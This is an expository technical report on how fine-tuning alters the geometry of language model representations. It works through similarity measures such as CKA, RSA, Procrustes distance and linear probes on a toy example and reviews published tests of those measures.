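# How fine-tuning changes the geometry of language model representations

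## What a representation is and what fine-tuning does to a model

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained neural network. Most language models in public use have been fine-tuned. A developer first trains a network to predict text, at great cost, and then trains it on far less data to answer questions, follow instructions or do some narrower job. Fine-tuning changes the network's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how it turns input into output, so it also changes the intermediate results the network computes along the way. These results are lists of numbers, or vectors, and a collection of vectors has a geometry. Some vectors lie close together, some point the same way, and the collection may spread widely in one direction and hardly at all in another. Researchers compare this geometry before and after fine-tuning to work out what the training kept,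 moved and destroyed.

### From a token to a cloud of points

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Almost all current models are transformers, a type of network that dates from 2017. A transformer first looks up each token of the text in a table that holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the computation as a running sum. Each layer computes something from a token's current vector and adds the result to that vector. If x is the vector going into a layer and f is the function the layer computes, the vector coming out is x + f(x). Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. No layer overwrites it, so a layer can remove earlier content only by adding its negative.

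A layer has two parts. The first, attention, brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, which in most language models are only those earlier in the text. The second works on each token's vector separately. Attention is why the vector for "bank", after a few layers, depends on whether the text so far has been about rivers or loans instead of being the same in every sentence. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. GPT-3, a large model OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers. The vectors have hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

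A representation is the vector that a model computes for an input at a given layer. A sentence of twenty tokens has twenty vectors at each layer, so a researcher who wants one vector per sentence usually takes either the vector at a single position (often the last, because the model computes its answer from it) or the average over all positions. Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, found that this choice heavily affected how much linguistic information they could recover from a model.

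For n inputs, one layer gives n vectors of d coordinates each, which form an n-by-d matrix. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), takes this matrix as its standard object of study. Each row is a point in d-dimensional space, so the whole matrix is a cloud of points. A thousand sentences might give a thousand points in 4,096 dimensions, where the formulas for distance and angle are the same as in two. Running the same sentences through the fine-tuned model gives a second matrix, in which row 17 still represents sentence 17, and any measured difference between the two clouds is drift.

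### What each kind of training changes

All the methods below adjust weights in small steps that lower a loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse by some standard. They differ in where the training text comes from and in how the loss scores it. In their standard forms, the losses depend only on the probabilities the model assigns to text. When a developer fine-tunes a model on legal questions, its representations change as a by-product, without the developer specifying how.

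Pretraining starts from random weights and trains the model to predict the next token across a large body of text. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published the data and checkpoints from every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then training on 100 billion tokens of more selective data and, for the version with 7 billion weights, another 50 billion tokens to accustom the model to long documents. These stages produce the structure the cloud has when fine-tuning begins.

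Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on fixed examples, each pairing a prompt with a good response. Training raises the probability of that response token by token, using essentially the same loss as pretraining but on chosen text. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the examples for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 were about 2.3 million worked solutions that two other models had written.

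In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a scorer rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The score, or reward, may come from a second network called a reward model. Developers first train the reward model on people's preferences between answers, then use it to train the language model (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025). When a program can check the answer, for instance by running code against tests, no reward model is needed, and the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The Olmo team also applied RLVR directly to the pretrained model, which lets researchers see what RL does without SFT.

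Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains a model on fixed pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. It needs neither a reward model nor new answers from the model being trained. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains why this is possible. The model that best maximises reward, with a penalty for departing from a frozen reference model, gives each answer its reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), up to a constant for each prompt, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Rearranging this equation gives the reward as β · log(model probability / reference probability) plus a constant for each prompt, which cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. The resulting loss falls as the preferred answer gains more probability, relative to the reference model, than the rejected answer does.

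LoRA (low-rank adaptation) restricts how fine-tuning can change the weights, and a developer can combine it with any of the fine-tuning methods above. It freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a correction BA to add to it, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they have about 131,000 trainable numbers, under 1% as many. The representations still change, because the model computes with W + BA instead of W alone.

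These stages usually follow one another, so "base model" means the model before the fine-tuning under study, even if it had already been fine-tuned. For example, the SFT stage of the conversational Olmo 3 started from the reasoning model's SFT checkpoint.

### Transfer learning

Fine-tuning needs comparatively little data because the network already computes features that suit the new task to some degree. This reuse of features is called transfer learning. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues measured how well features transfer from each layer of an image classifier in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), and researchers have since studied much the same questions in language models.

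"How transferable are features in deep neural networks?" (Yosinski et al., 2014) randomly split the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into halves A and B, and trained an eight-layer network on each half. It then copied the first one to seven layers of the A network, froze them, put new random layers on top and trained only the new layers on B. If the copied layers computed something of general use, this hybrid should match a network trained on B from the start, which classified 62.5% of images correctly. The hybrid nearly matched it with one or two copied layers, did slightly worse with three, and showed a larger drop with four to seven.

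Accuracy falls when frozen layers are transferred to a new task, partly because higher layers specialise in their original task and partly because neighbouring layers adapt to each other during training. Yosinski and colleagues showed the second effect in a control experiment. They copied the lower layers of a trained network, froze them and trained new upper layers on the same task and data. Accuracy still fell when they split the network in the middle, because the new upper layers could not recover the original fit alone. This effect caused most of the loss at layers 3 to 5, while specialisation caused most of it at layers 6 and 7.

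Letting the copied layers train as well, which is fine-tuning as this report uses the term, eliminated the drop in performance. The transferred networks beat those trained only on B by 1.6% on average, and by 2.1% with at least five copied layers. That advantage remained after 450,000 training steps on the new task, so the networks kept something from the first task. These were small image networks, and the layer numbers do not apply to a transformer with dozens of layers. The more relevant finding for this report is that layers co-adapt, so what a layer computes is useful only to later layers that fit it.

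### Why the raw coordinates mean little

Subtracting one model's matrix from the other's, coordinate by coordinate, is an unreliable measure of drift because two models can differ in every coordinate and still compute the same function.

If a representation is the vector (3, 1) and a unit in the next layer has weights (2, 1), the unit computes 3×2 + 1×1 = 7. Rotating both by a quarter turn changes the vector to (−1, 3) and the weights to (−1, 2), but the result is still (−1)×(−1) + 3×2 = 7.

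*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos et al., 2024) proves that the same trick works on a whole transformer. Let X be the matrix of vectors and Q a rotation or reflection, so that multiplying by Q and then by its transpose Qᵀ changes nothing. The method multiplies the initial lookup table by Q, so every vector starts out rotated. It multiplies each matrix W through which a layer reads the residual stream by Qᵀ, so the layer computes XQ · QᵀW, which equals XW, as before. It multiplies each matrix through which a layer writes by Q, so that what the layer adds is rotated to match, and it undoes the rotation in the final matrix that produces the token scores. The new network has different weights and representations but gives the same output for every input. Ashkboos and colleagues used this to compress models by rotating the vectors so that the least important directions lined up with particular coordinates,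 then deleting those coordinates. They removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B and kept 99% of its performance on a set of standard tasks.

This symmetry depends on how the transformer rescales its vectors between layers. The simplest form of rescaling divides a vector by its length, which rotation doesn't change. In practice each coordinate also has its own learned multiplier, so one must first fold these multipliers into the neighbouring weights. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) shows that if the multipliers stay in place and differ from one another, the only rotations and reflections that remain symmetries are those that reorder coordinates or flip their signs. LayerNorm, an older form of rescaling, also subtracts the average of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this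 singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, so models that use LayerNorm need conversion before the argument applies.

In trained transformers, individual coordinates can be more meaningful than random directions, contrary to what the theory implies. Anthropic's *privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* provisionally attributes this to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales its steps separately for each coordinate. Training can therefore give coordinates some significance, though the function that the model computes doesn't require it.

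Rotation doesn't change lengths, distances or angles, so researchers prefer to compare those. Comparing coordinates directly is less of a problem between a fine-tuned model and its base than between two models trained from different random starts, because the fine-tuned model begins with the base model's coordinates and often stays close to them. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) could join the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another without any conversion because both came from the same pretrained weights.

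### Three senses of "preserved"

If a base model's representations encode the tense of a sentence, a claim that fine-tuning preserved tense could mean several things. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the frozen vectors, may still be able to tell past from present. The vectors may have kept their arrangement, so that sentences whose vectors were close together before fine-tuning are still close together afterward. Or the model's output may still depend on tense. There are separate measures for each of these.

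The distances between a layer's vectors, the information a probe can recover from them, and their effect on the model's output can change separately. Rotating the vectors without changing the next layer's weights preserves every distance, and a newly trained probe can recover tense as well as before, but the next layer now applies the wrong weights and the output may be nonsense. Stretching the vectors tenfold along one direction and shrinking the next layer's weights along that direction to compensate makes the distances very different, but the probe still works and, ignoring the rescaling between layers, the output is the same. Tense might also lie along a direction in which the vectors barely vary, and flattening that direction would remove tense while leaving the distances almost unchanged. The only firm link is that a model cannot use information its representations do not contain, though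 a linear probe may miss information that is encoded nonlinearly.

In 2020, Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and two relatives, RoBERTa and ALBERT, to label film reviews as positive or negative. These small transformers take in a whole sentence at once and were then the usual starting point for text classification. They then trained probes to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, which tests whether the representations still carry word order. For probes using averaged vectors, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in the lower half of each network and by about 3 to 5 points in the upper half, so word order was somewhat harder to read but mostly still there.

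In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) tested whether such classifiers use word order. They fine-tuned the same three kinds of model on the same reviews, then randomly shuffled the words in sentences that the classifiers had labelled correctly. About 84% of the labels stayed correct, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. One classifier rated "the film 's performances are thrilling" as positive with full confidence, and did the same for three scrambled versions. The word "thrilling" was mostly enough, wherever it appeared. But models that Pham and colleagues fine-tuned to judge grammaticality correctly rejected most sentences after shuffling, so the architecture can use word order when the task requires it.

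Together, the two studies suggest that a model fine-tuned on sentiment still encodes a good deal of syntax but makes little use of it. This inference combines results from separately trained models, and word order is only one part of syntax. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues reached a similar view for other tasks in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020). After they fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, a probe for grammatical relations scored about half a point lower than on the original BERT. The same probe scored 18 points lower on a network with random weights. Earlier studies had found that models fine-tuned on this task often rely on shortcuts such as words the two sentences share.

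More recent models also contain information that probes can read but the models' answers don't use. In these models, fine-tuning can close this gap as well as open it. Laubrock compared six base models of 4 to 12 billion weights with their fine-tuned versions. Probes could tell true from false negated statements ("The city of Bokaro is not in China") almost perfectly in every model, both before and after fine-tuning. Several base models still answered poorly when asked, and fine-tuning improved their answers. Probes also did well at telling whether a human or an AI had written a German text, but on this question fine-tuning on average made the models' own answers worse.

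## How change between two representations is measured

A measure of drift takes two matrices of representations, X from the base model and Y from the fine-tuned model, and returns a single score. Both matrices have one row for each of the same n inputs. Any single score discards most of the information in the matrices. The measures differ mainly in what they discard, which can be shown with four points in a plane.

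Suppose the base model represents inputs 1 to 4 as (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Consider three things fine-tuning might do to them:

- Case A turns every point by 90 degrees, giving (0, 3), (0, −3), (−1, 0) and (1, 0).
- Case B sets the second coordinate to zero, giving (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 0).
- Case C divides the first coordinate by 3 and multiplies the second by 3, giving (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3).

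Case A leaves the arrangement of the points intact. In case B, inputs 3 and 4 become identical, so no later layer can use these vectors to distinguish them. Case C keeps all four inputs distinct but reverses which pair is far apart. The points average to zero in every case, so they don't need to be centered first.

### Mean cosine

The simplest score compares each vector with its earlier version. The cosine of the angle between vectors x and y is x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖), where x·y is the dot product (the sum of the products of matching coordinates) and ‖x‖ is the length of x. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Averaging it over the n inputs gives the mean cosine.

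In case A, the dot product for input 1 is 3×0 + 0×3 = 0, and it is also 0 for the other three inputs. The mean cosine is therefore 0, although the distances between inputs have not changed. In case C, the mean cosine is 1 because each vector has changed only in length. In case B, the cosine is 1 for the first two inputs and undefined for the other two, because a zero vector has no direction. Software that sets undefined cosines to 0 would report a mean of 0.5.

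The mean cosine does not depend on the vectors' lengths, but it changes if one model's whole set of vectors rotates or shifts. It therefore measures whether each input's vector still points in the same direction in the base model's coordinates. This is useful when the next layer's weights have barely changed, because that layer still uses those coordinates.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) measures the distance between old and new activations directly, which also registers changes in length. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues describes a version that disregards rotation by first rotating one cloud onto the other as closely as possible and then averaging the cosines. This version gives 1 in case A.

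### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brain areas, individuals and even species. Two brains have no common coordinates, so RSA compares distances between inputs instead of the vectors themselves. It takes three steps:

1. Compute the distance between every pair of inputs in X, which gives a list of n(n−1)/2 numbers.
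2. Do the same in Y.
3. Correlate the two lists.

In the first step, the original method subtracts the correlation between two vectors from 1. The example uses ordinary distance instead because its vectors have only two coordinates, so their correlation is always 1, −1 or undefined. The third step normally uses Spearman correlation, which depends only on the order of the numbers.

In the base model, inputs 1 and 2 are 6 apart, inputs 3 and 4 are 2 apart, and the four mixed pairs are each √10 (about 3.16) apart. Case A changes none of these distances, so RSA is 1. In case B the distances become 6, 0 and 3. Their order is unchanged, so RSA is still 1, even though inputs 3 and 4 have merged. Pearson correlation, which uses the sizes of the distances, would give 0.95. In case C the distances of 6 and 2 swap, and RSA is −1, the lowest possible score.

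With Euclidean distance and Spearman correlation, RSA is unaffected by rotation, reflection, shifting, uniform scaling and any other change that preserves the order of the distances. It is a good measure of whether the model still ranks pairs of inputs by similarity in the same order, but it doesn't measure how much the distances have changed.

### Linear CKA

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) also compares patterns of similarity between inputs, but it uses dot products and keeps their sizes. First subtract from each column of X its average, so that the cloud is centred on zero, and do the same for Y. Then XXᵀ is an n-by-n table holding the dot product of every pair of inputs, including each input with itself. Linear CKA is the cosine between the two tables, treated as long vectors:

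CKA = (sum of products of matching entries in XXᵀ and YYᵀ) / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖)

Here the length ‖·‖ of a matrix, its Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced CKA for comparing networks and gave an equivalent form, which is cheaper when there are more inputs than dimensions:

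CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

For the base points, the table contains 9, −9, −9 and 9 for inputs 1 and 2, and 1, −1, −1 and 1 for inputs 3 and 4. All other entries are zero. The squares of the entries add up to 4×81 + 4×1 = 328. Case A produces the same table, so CKA = 328/328 = 1. In case B, the entries for inputs 3 and 4 become zero, so the products of matching entries add up to 324 and CKA = 324 / (√328 × √324) = 324 / (18.11 × 18) = 0.994. In case C, the 9s and 1s are swapped, so the products add up to 8×9 = 72 and CKA = 72/328 = 0.22.

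The score in case B is so high because CKA squares the dot products, which are already in squared units. The second coordinate accounts for 2 of the 20 units of squared length in the cloud, or 10% of the variance, but only 4 of the 328 units in the CKA sum, or 1.2%. A few high-variance directions can therefore determine the score almost alone, and a model can lose a distinction along a low-variance direction with hardly any effect on CKA.

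CKA stays the same when a representation is rotated, reflected, uniformly scaled or, because of the centring, shifted, but it changes when the representation is stretched along one direction. Kornblith and colleagues chose these properties deliberately. Earlier measures based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which looks for matching combinations of coordinates in the two matrices, are unchanged by any invertible linear map. Case C is such a map, so CCA gives it a perfect score. The argument for ignoring such maps is that the next layer could undo them by adjusting its weights.

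Kornblith and colleagues objected that a measure unaffected by invertible linear maps is useless when the representations have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. An invertible linear map can turn any thousand linearly independent vectors in 4,096 dimensions into any other thousand linearly independent vectors, so every such pair of representations gets the same score. They also pointed out that stretching a representation affects training, because gradient descent learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most.

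Linear CKA scores unrelated representations above zero when there are few inputs relative to the number of dimensions, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. An unbiased version of CKA removes this inflation by leaving out each input's dot product with itself and correcting for the remaining bias.

### CKNNA and nearest neighbours

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) tested whether image and language models represent things more similarly as they improve. They first used CKA, which counts every pair of inputs, and found only a very weak trend. They argued that the exact similarity between, say, an orange and Bill Gates may not matter, so they also used CKNNA (centered kernel nearest-neighbour alignment), which counts only close pairs.

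For each input i, find its k nearest neighbours in X and in Y. Set α(i, j) to 1 if j is a neighbour of i in both, and to 0 otherwise. With K and L as the tables of centred dot products for X and Y, define:

Align(X, Y) = sum over all i ≠ j of α(i, j) · K(i, j) · L(i, j)

CKNNA = Align(X, Y) / √(Align(X, X) · Align(Y, Y))

With k = 1, inputs 3 and 4 are each other's nearest neighbour in the base model. Inputs 1 and 2 are each equally close to inputs 3 and 4, but the dot products for those pairs are zero, so the choice of neighbour doesn't affect the result. Align(X, X) is therefore (−1)² + (−1)² = 2. Case A has the same neighbours and dot products, so its CKNNA is 2/√(2×2) = 1. Case C has no shared neighbours and scores 0. In case B the merged points sit at the origin, so every dot product that counts is zero and the formula becomes 0/0. With k = 3 every other input counts as a neighbour,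 and case B scores 162/√(164×162) = 0.994, the same as CKA.

CKNNA is unchanged by the same operations as CKA, and it is useful for testing whether small neighbourhoods are preserved. A pair that is distant in either model contributes nothing to the numerator, so the score is a poor measure of how whole groups lie relative to one another. The result also depends on k and on the implementation. Huh and colleagues centre the dot products before selecting neighbours, whereas Gröger and colleagues define CKNNA with centring after selection.

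A simpler related measure, the mutual nearest-neighbour score, is the average fraction of each input's k nearest neighbours that are the same in both models. In case B, inputs 3 and 4 are still nearest neighbours, although the distance between them has fallen from 2 to 0. With k = 1, the score is therefore 1, the maximum, if ties for inputs 1 and 2 are broken the same way in both models. For unrelated representations of n inputs, the expected score is k/(n−1), which is about 0.01 for ten neighbours among a thousand inputs but 1/3 for one neighbour among four. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) notes that the score approaches 1 for any two models as k approaches the full set.

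### Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance measures what remains different after one cloud has been rotated onto the other. Centre both matrices and divide each by its Frobenius norm, so that both have total size 1. Then find the rotation or reflection Q that makes YQ as close as possible to X:

d = smallest value of ‖X − YQ‖ over all rotations and reflections Q

There is no need to search for Q. Any matrix can be written as a rotation or reflection, then a stretch along each axis, then another rotation or reflection. This is the singular value decomposition, and the stretch factors are the singular values. If XᵀY = UΣVᵀ is that decomposition, the best Q is VUᵀ. The distance follows from the singular values alone:

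d² = 2 − 2 × (sum of the singular values of XᵀY)

In case A, rotating the new cloud back a quarter turn makes the two clouds identical, so d = 0. In case B, the base cloud has norm √20 = 4.47 and the new cloud has norm √18 = 4.24. Before normalisation, XᵀY has 18 in one corner and zeros elsewhere, so its singular values are 18 and 0. Dividing 18 by both norms gives 18/(4.47×4.24) = 0.949, so d = √(2 − 1.897) = 0.32. In case C, both singular values are 6 and both norms are √20, so d = √(2 − 2×12/20) = 0.89.

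The largest possible Procrustes distance d is √2, about 1.41, so the 0.32 in case B is almost a quarter of the scale. The corresponding change in CKA, 1 − 0.994 = 0.006, is less than 1% of its scale. Procrustes distance adds singular values where CKA adds their squares, so low-variance directions count for more than they do in CKA. If fine-tuning flattens principal directions that hold a share v of the variance and leaves the rest unchanged, d is approximately √v. Flattening 10% of the variance gives 0.32, and flattening 1% gives 0.10. Losing a distinction that depends on a ten-thousandth of the variance would change d by only about 0.01.

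With this preprocessing, Procrustes distance is unchanged by rotation, reflection, shifting and uniform scaling, so it measures only the change that these transformations cannot account for. It does not show which inputs moved, and it cannot distinguish a harmless rotation from one that misaligns the representation with the next layer's weights.

Published values use two different scales. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) uses d, which ranges from 0 to √2. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) uses d², which ranges from 0 to 2. Case B is 0.10 on this second scale.

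### Principal angles and projector overlap

Principal angles can show whether the representations still vary in the same directions. Principal component analysis first finds the direction in which a set of representations varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. The first k directions span a subspace, and principal angles describe how far one such subspace is turned from another. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle, up to the kth, is found the same way among directions perpendicular to those already used in the same subspace.

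To compute the angles, put the k directions for the base model in the columns of a matrix U and those for the fine-tuned model in V. The singular values of UᵀV are the cosines of the principal angles. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, condense the angles θ into two scores:

projector overlap = ‖UᵀV‖² / k = average of cos²θ

projection distance = √(sum of sin²θ)

The name comes from the projector UUᵀ, the matrix that maps any vector to its nearest point in the subspace. An overlap of 1 means the subspaces are identical, and 0 means they are at right angles.

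With k = 1, the base direction is (1, 0). In case A it becomes (0, 1), so the angle is 90 degrees and the overlap is 0. In case B it is still (1, 0), so the overlap is 1. In case C the second coordinate now varies most, so the overlap is 0. With k = 2, both subspaces in cases A and C are the whole plane, so the overlap is 1. Case B has only one direction left. When ranks differ, Wang and colleagues cut both subspaces to the smaller rank, so the overlap in case B is still 1 despite the lost direction.

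These scores don't change when points move within the subspace or the cloud stretches along its axes, as long as the same k directions still have the most variance. Rotating the whole cloud generally does change them, so they require shared coordinates, as the mean cosine does. The scores can also be unstable. If the kth and (k+1)th directions have almost equal variance, a slight change in the data can swap their order, and the angle then jumps to 90 degrees.

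The subspace can be computed from only some of the representation's units. Wang and colleagues studied two behaviours, repeating text in a loop and agreeing with a user's stated belief. For each, they trained a classifier to pick out a small set of units associated with the behaviour, then took the main directions of variation among those units. They caution that a direction with high variance may not separate outputs that show the behaviour from outputs that don't, and they also checked their results using directions chosen to separate the two.

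### Effective rank and the decay of the spectrum

A cloud's spectrum is the list of its variances along the principal directions, λ₁, λ₂ and so on, in decreasing order. The number that are not zero is the ordinary rank, which is rarely informative because almost every direction in a real cloud has a little variance. Effective rank weights the directions. A common definition turns the variances into shares, pᵢ = λᵢ / (sum of all λ), and takes the exponential of their entropy:

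effective rank = exp(−sum of pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If m directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the effective rank is m. The base points have sums of squares of 18 and 2 along the two axes, so the shares of variance are 0.9 and 0.1. The entropy of these shares is 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325, and the effective rank is exp(0.325) = 1.38. Cases A and C have the same shares as the base points, so their effective rank is also 1.38. In case B it falls to 1.

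The term "effective rank" is also used for other formulas. One computes the shares from the singular values of X, which are the square roots of the sums of squares, and gives 1.75 for the base points. Another, the participation ratio, is (sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²) and gives 400/328 = 1.22. Effective ranks from two studies are comparable only if both used the same formula.

The decay of the spectrum describes its shape in more detail. If the variances roughly follow a power law, λᵢ ∝ i^(−α), then a log-log plot of the variances against i is roughly a straight line with slope −α. A larger α means variance is concentrated in fewer directions. The base points give 18/2 = 2^α, so α ≈ 3.17, though two points always fit a line exactly. With hundreds of directions, the estimate depends on which part of the curve one fits.

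Both measures describe a single cloud, so measuring change means computing them once for each representation and comparing the results. Rotating, shifting or uniformly scaling a cloud does not change them. Shuffling the inputs doesn't either, because the measures do not depend on which point belongs to which input. They can show that a cloud has collapsed into fewer directions or spread into more. However, an unchanged effective rank is weak evidence that anything else stayed the same. In case C, it stays the same even though the strong and weak directions trade places.

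### Linear probes

None of the measures above involves what the inputs mean. A linear probe does, because a researcher chooses a property and labels the inputs with it. For a yes-or-no property, the probe computes

probability of "yes" = σ(w·x + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b, and the score is the accuracy on inputs that the probe has not seen. To measure the effect of fine-tuning, a researcher trains one probe on the base model's representations and another on the fine-tuned model's, then compares their accuracies.

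Suppose each of the four points stands for many similar inputs, and the property separates inputs like 3 from inputs like 4. A probe with w = (0, 1) separates them perfectly in the base model. In case A a new probe with w = (−1, 0) does equally well, and in case C the original probe still works. In case B the two kinds of input have the same vector, so no probe can do better than guessing, even though the CKA score was 0.994. A probe for the difference between inputs 1 and 2 would also have missed this loss, because probes can only detect changes in the properties a researcher chooses to test.

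In principle, an invertible linear map, even one that stretches the space, does not change the accuracy of a newly trained probe, because the probe can adjust its weights to compensate. In practice, penalties on large weights and limited training make scale matter somewhat. Applying the old probe to the new representations is a stricter test. In case A, the old probe, with w = (0, 1), computes 0 for both (−1, 0) and (1, 0), so it fails. An unchanged next layer would also fail if it used the same direction.

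A probe can also fail when the representation contains the information. For example, no straight line separates inputs 1 and 2 from inputs 3 and 4, because the midpoint of each pair is the origin, but a classifier that used the length of the vectors could separate them. When the representation has at least as many dimensions as there are training inputs, a probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones, so high accuracy on those inputs is not evidence that the representation contains the information. Probe accuracy is easier to interpret against a baseline, such as the network with random weights that Merchant and colleagues probed alongside BERT.

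The scores for all three cases are as follows.

| Measure | Case A (rotation) | Case B (two inputs merge) | Case C (stretch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine | 0 | 1 for two inputs, undefined for two | 1 |
| RSA (ordinary distance, Spearman) | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.994 | 0.22 |
| CKNNA, k = 1 | 1 | undefined | 0 |
| Procrustes distance (0 to 1.41) | 0 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| Projector overlap, k = 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
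| Effective rank (1.38 before) | 1.38 | 1 | 1.38 |
| New probe, input 3 against input 4 | succeeds | fails | succeeds |

### Choices that change the score

The formulas leave several decisions to the researcher, and these can matter as much as the choice of measure.

The choice of test inputs determines which directions have high variance. Suppose the test set contained nine copies each of inputs 3 and 4 instead of one. The second coordinate would then have as much variance as the first, and the flattening in case B would lower CKA to 0.71 instead of 0.994. With inputs 1 and 2 alone, CKA would be exactly 1. A model fine-tuned on medical text may therefore appear to have changed a lot or a little depending on how much medical text is in the test set. Billa used a fixed set of 290 inputs, then repeated the measurement with random Wikipedia sentences, and the ranking of results did not change.

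The result also depends on which token positions are used. Huh and colleagues compared image models with language models given the images' captions. They found strong alignment when they averaged over all of a caption's tokens, but not when they used only the last one. Wang and colleagues averaged only over the part of the text where the behaviour they were studying could appear. Billa averaged over all tokens except padding, the filler that makes texts in a batch equally long. Including padding would mix in vectors that represent no text.

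Averaging can also hide change. If the four points in the example were the tokens of one sentence, their average would be (0, 0) both before and after fine-tuning in all three cases.

Centring matters when the vectors share a large common component. Adding 10 to both coordinates of every base point and every case A point raises the mean cosine from 0 to 0.98, because all the vectors then point roughly towards (10, 10). The same shift in case C raises CKA from 0.22 to 0.99 if one skips centring. CKA and Procrustes distance normally include centring, but the mean cosine usually doesn't, so a high mean cosine may reflect only an offset that both models share.

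Normalisation can mean at least three different operations. Billa, and also Ding and colleagues, divide a whole matrix by its Frobenius norm, which removes only the overall size. Huh and colleagues scale each vector to length 1, which removes differences in length between inputs. In the example, this turns both the base points and the case C points into (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), so CKA rises from 0.22 to 1. Wang and colleagues divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, using only their selected units. This operation also makes the base points and case C identical, but it depends on the coordinate axes, so rotation can change the resulting scores. Huh and colleagues also cut off everything above the 95th percentile, because a few coordinates in transformers reach extreme values that would otherwise dominate the distances.

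## When the measures mislead

In the four-point example, CKA stayed at 0.994 while two inputs became indistinguishable. That example was contrived, and real networks might rarely change this way. Researchers have tested the measures on real networks by altering the networks in ways whose effects they could check independently, then comparing the scores with those effects.

### Tests against function

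Ding and colleagues tested CKA, Procrustes distance and PWCCA for sensitivity and specificity, terms borrowed from statistics. A measure is sensitive if it responds to changes that affect what a network can do, and specific if it ignores changes that don't. PWCCA is a version of CCA that gives more weight to the directions that account for more of the representation.

One test of specificity uses BERT models pretrained on the same data from different random starts. These models behave much alike, so layer 7 of one should be closer to layer 7 of another than to a distant layer of its own network. Under PWCCA, however, the two layer 7s were further apart than layer 7 was from any other layer in the same model. CKA did much better, placing layer 7 closer to the other model's layer 7 than to layers 4 and 10 of its own. Procrustes distance did better than PWCCA but worse than CKA.

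Ding and colleagues tested the sensitivity of similarity measures by deleting a layer's principal components one at a time, lowest variance first, and tracking how well a linear probe could still classify the sentiment of film reviews. They counted a deletion as detected once the measured distance between the original and reduced layer exceeded the usual distance between two models with different random starts. In BERT's last layer, CKA did not reach that threshold until 97% of the 768 components were gone. By then probe accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Procrustes distance reached its threshold with about 85% of components deleted and accuracy at about 70%, and PWCCA with about 55% deleted and accuracy at about 75%. They conclude that CKA detects changes only in the top ten or so components.

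PWCCA probably succeeded here for the same reason it failed in the first test. It gives considerable weight to low-variance directions, which hold some useful information but also much of the noise from random initialization.

Ding and colleagues then replaced these pass-or-fail tests with correlations. They chose the representation in a set with the highest accuracy on a given task as the reference. For each of the others, they computed its distance from the reference and how much less accurate it was. They then measured how closely the rankings by distance and by accuracy gap agreed, with 1 meaning a perfect match. The table shows most of their results for language models.

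| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | Sentiment (probe) | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted components | Sentiment (probe) | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

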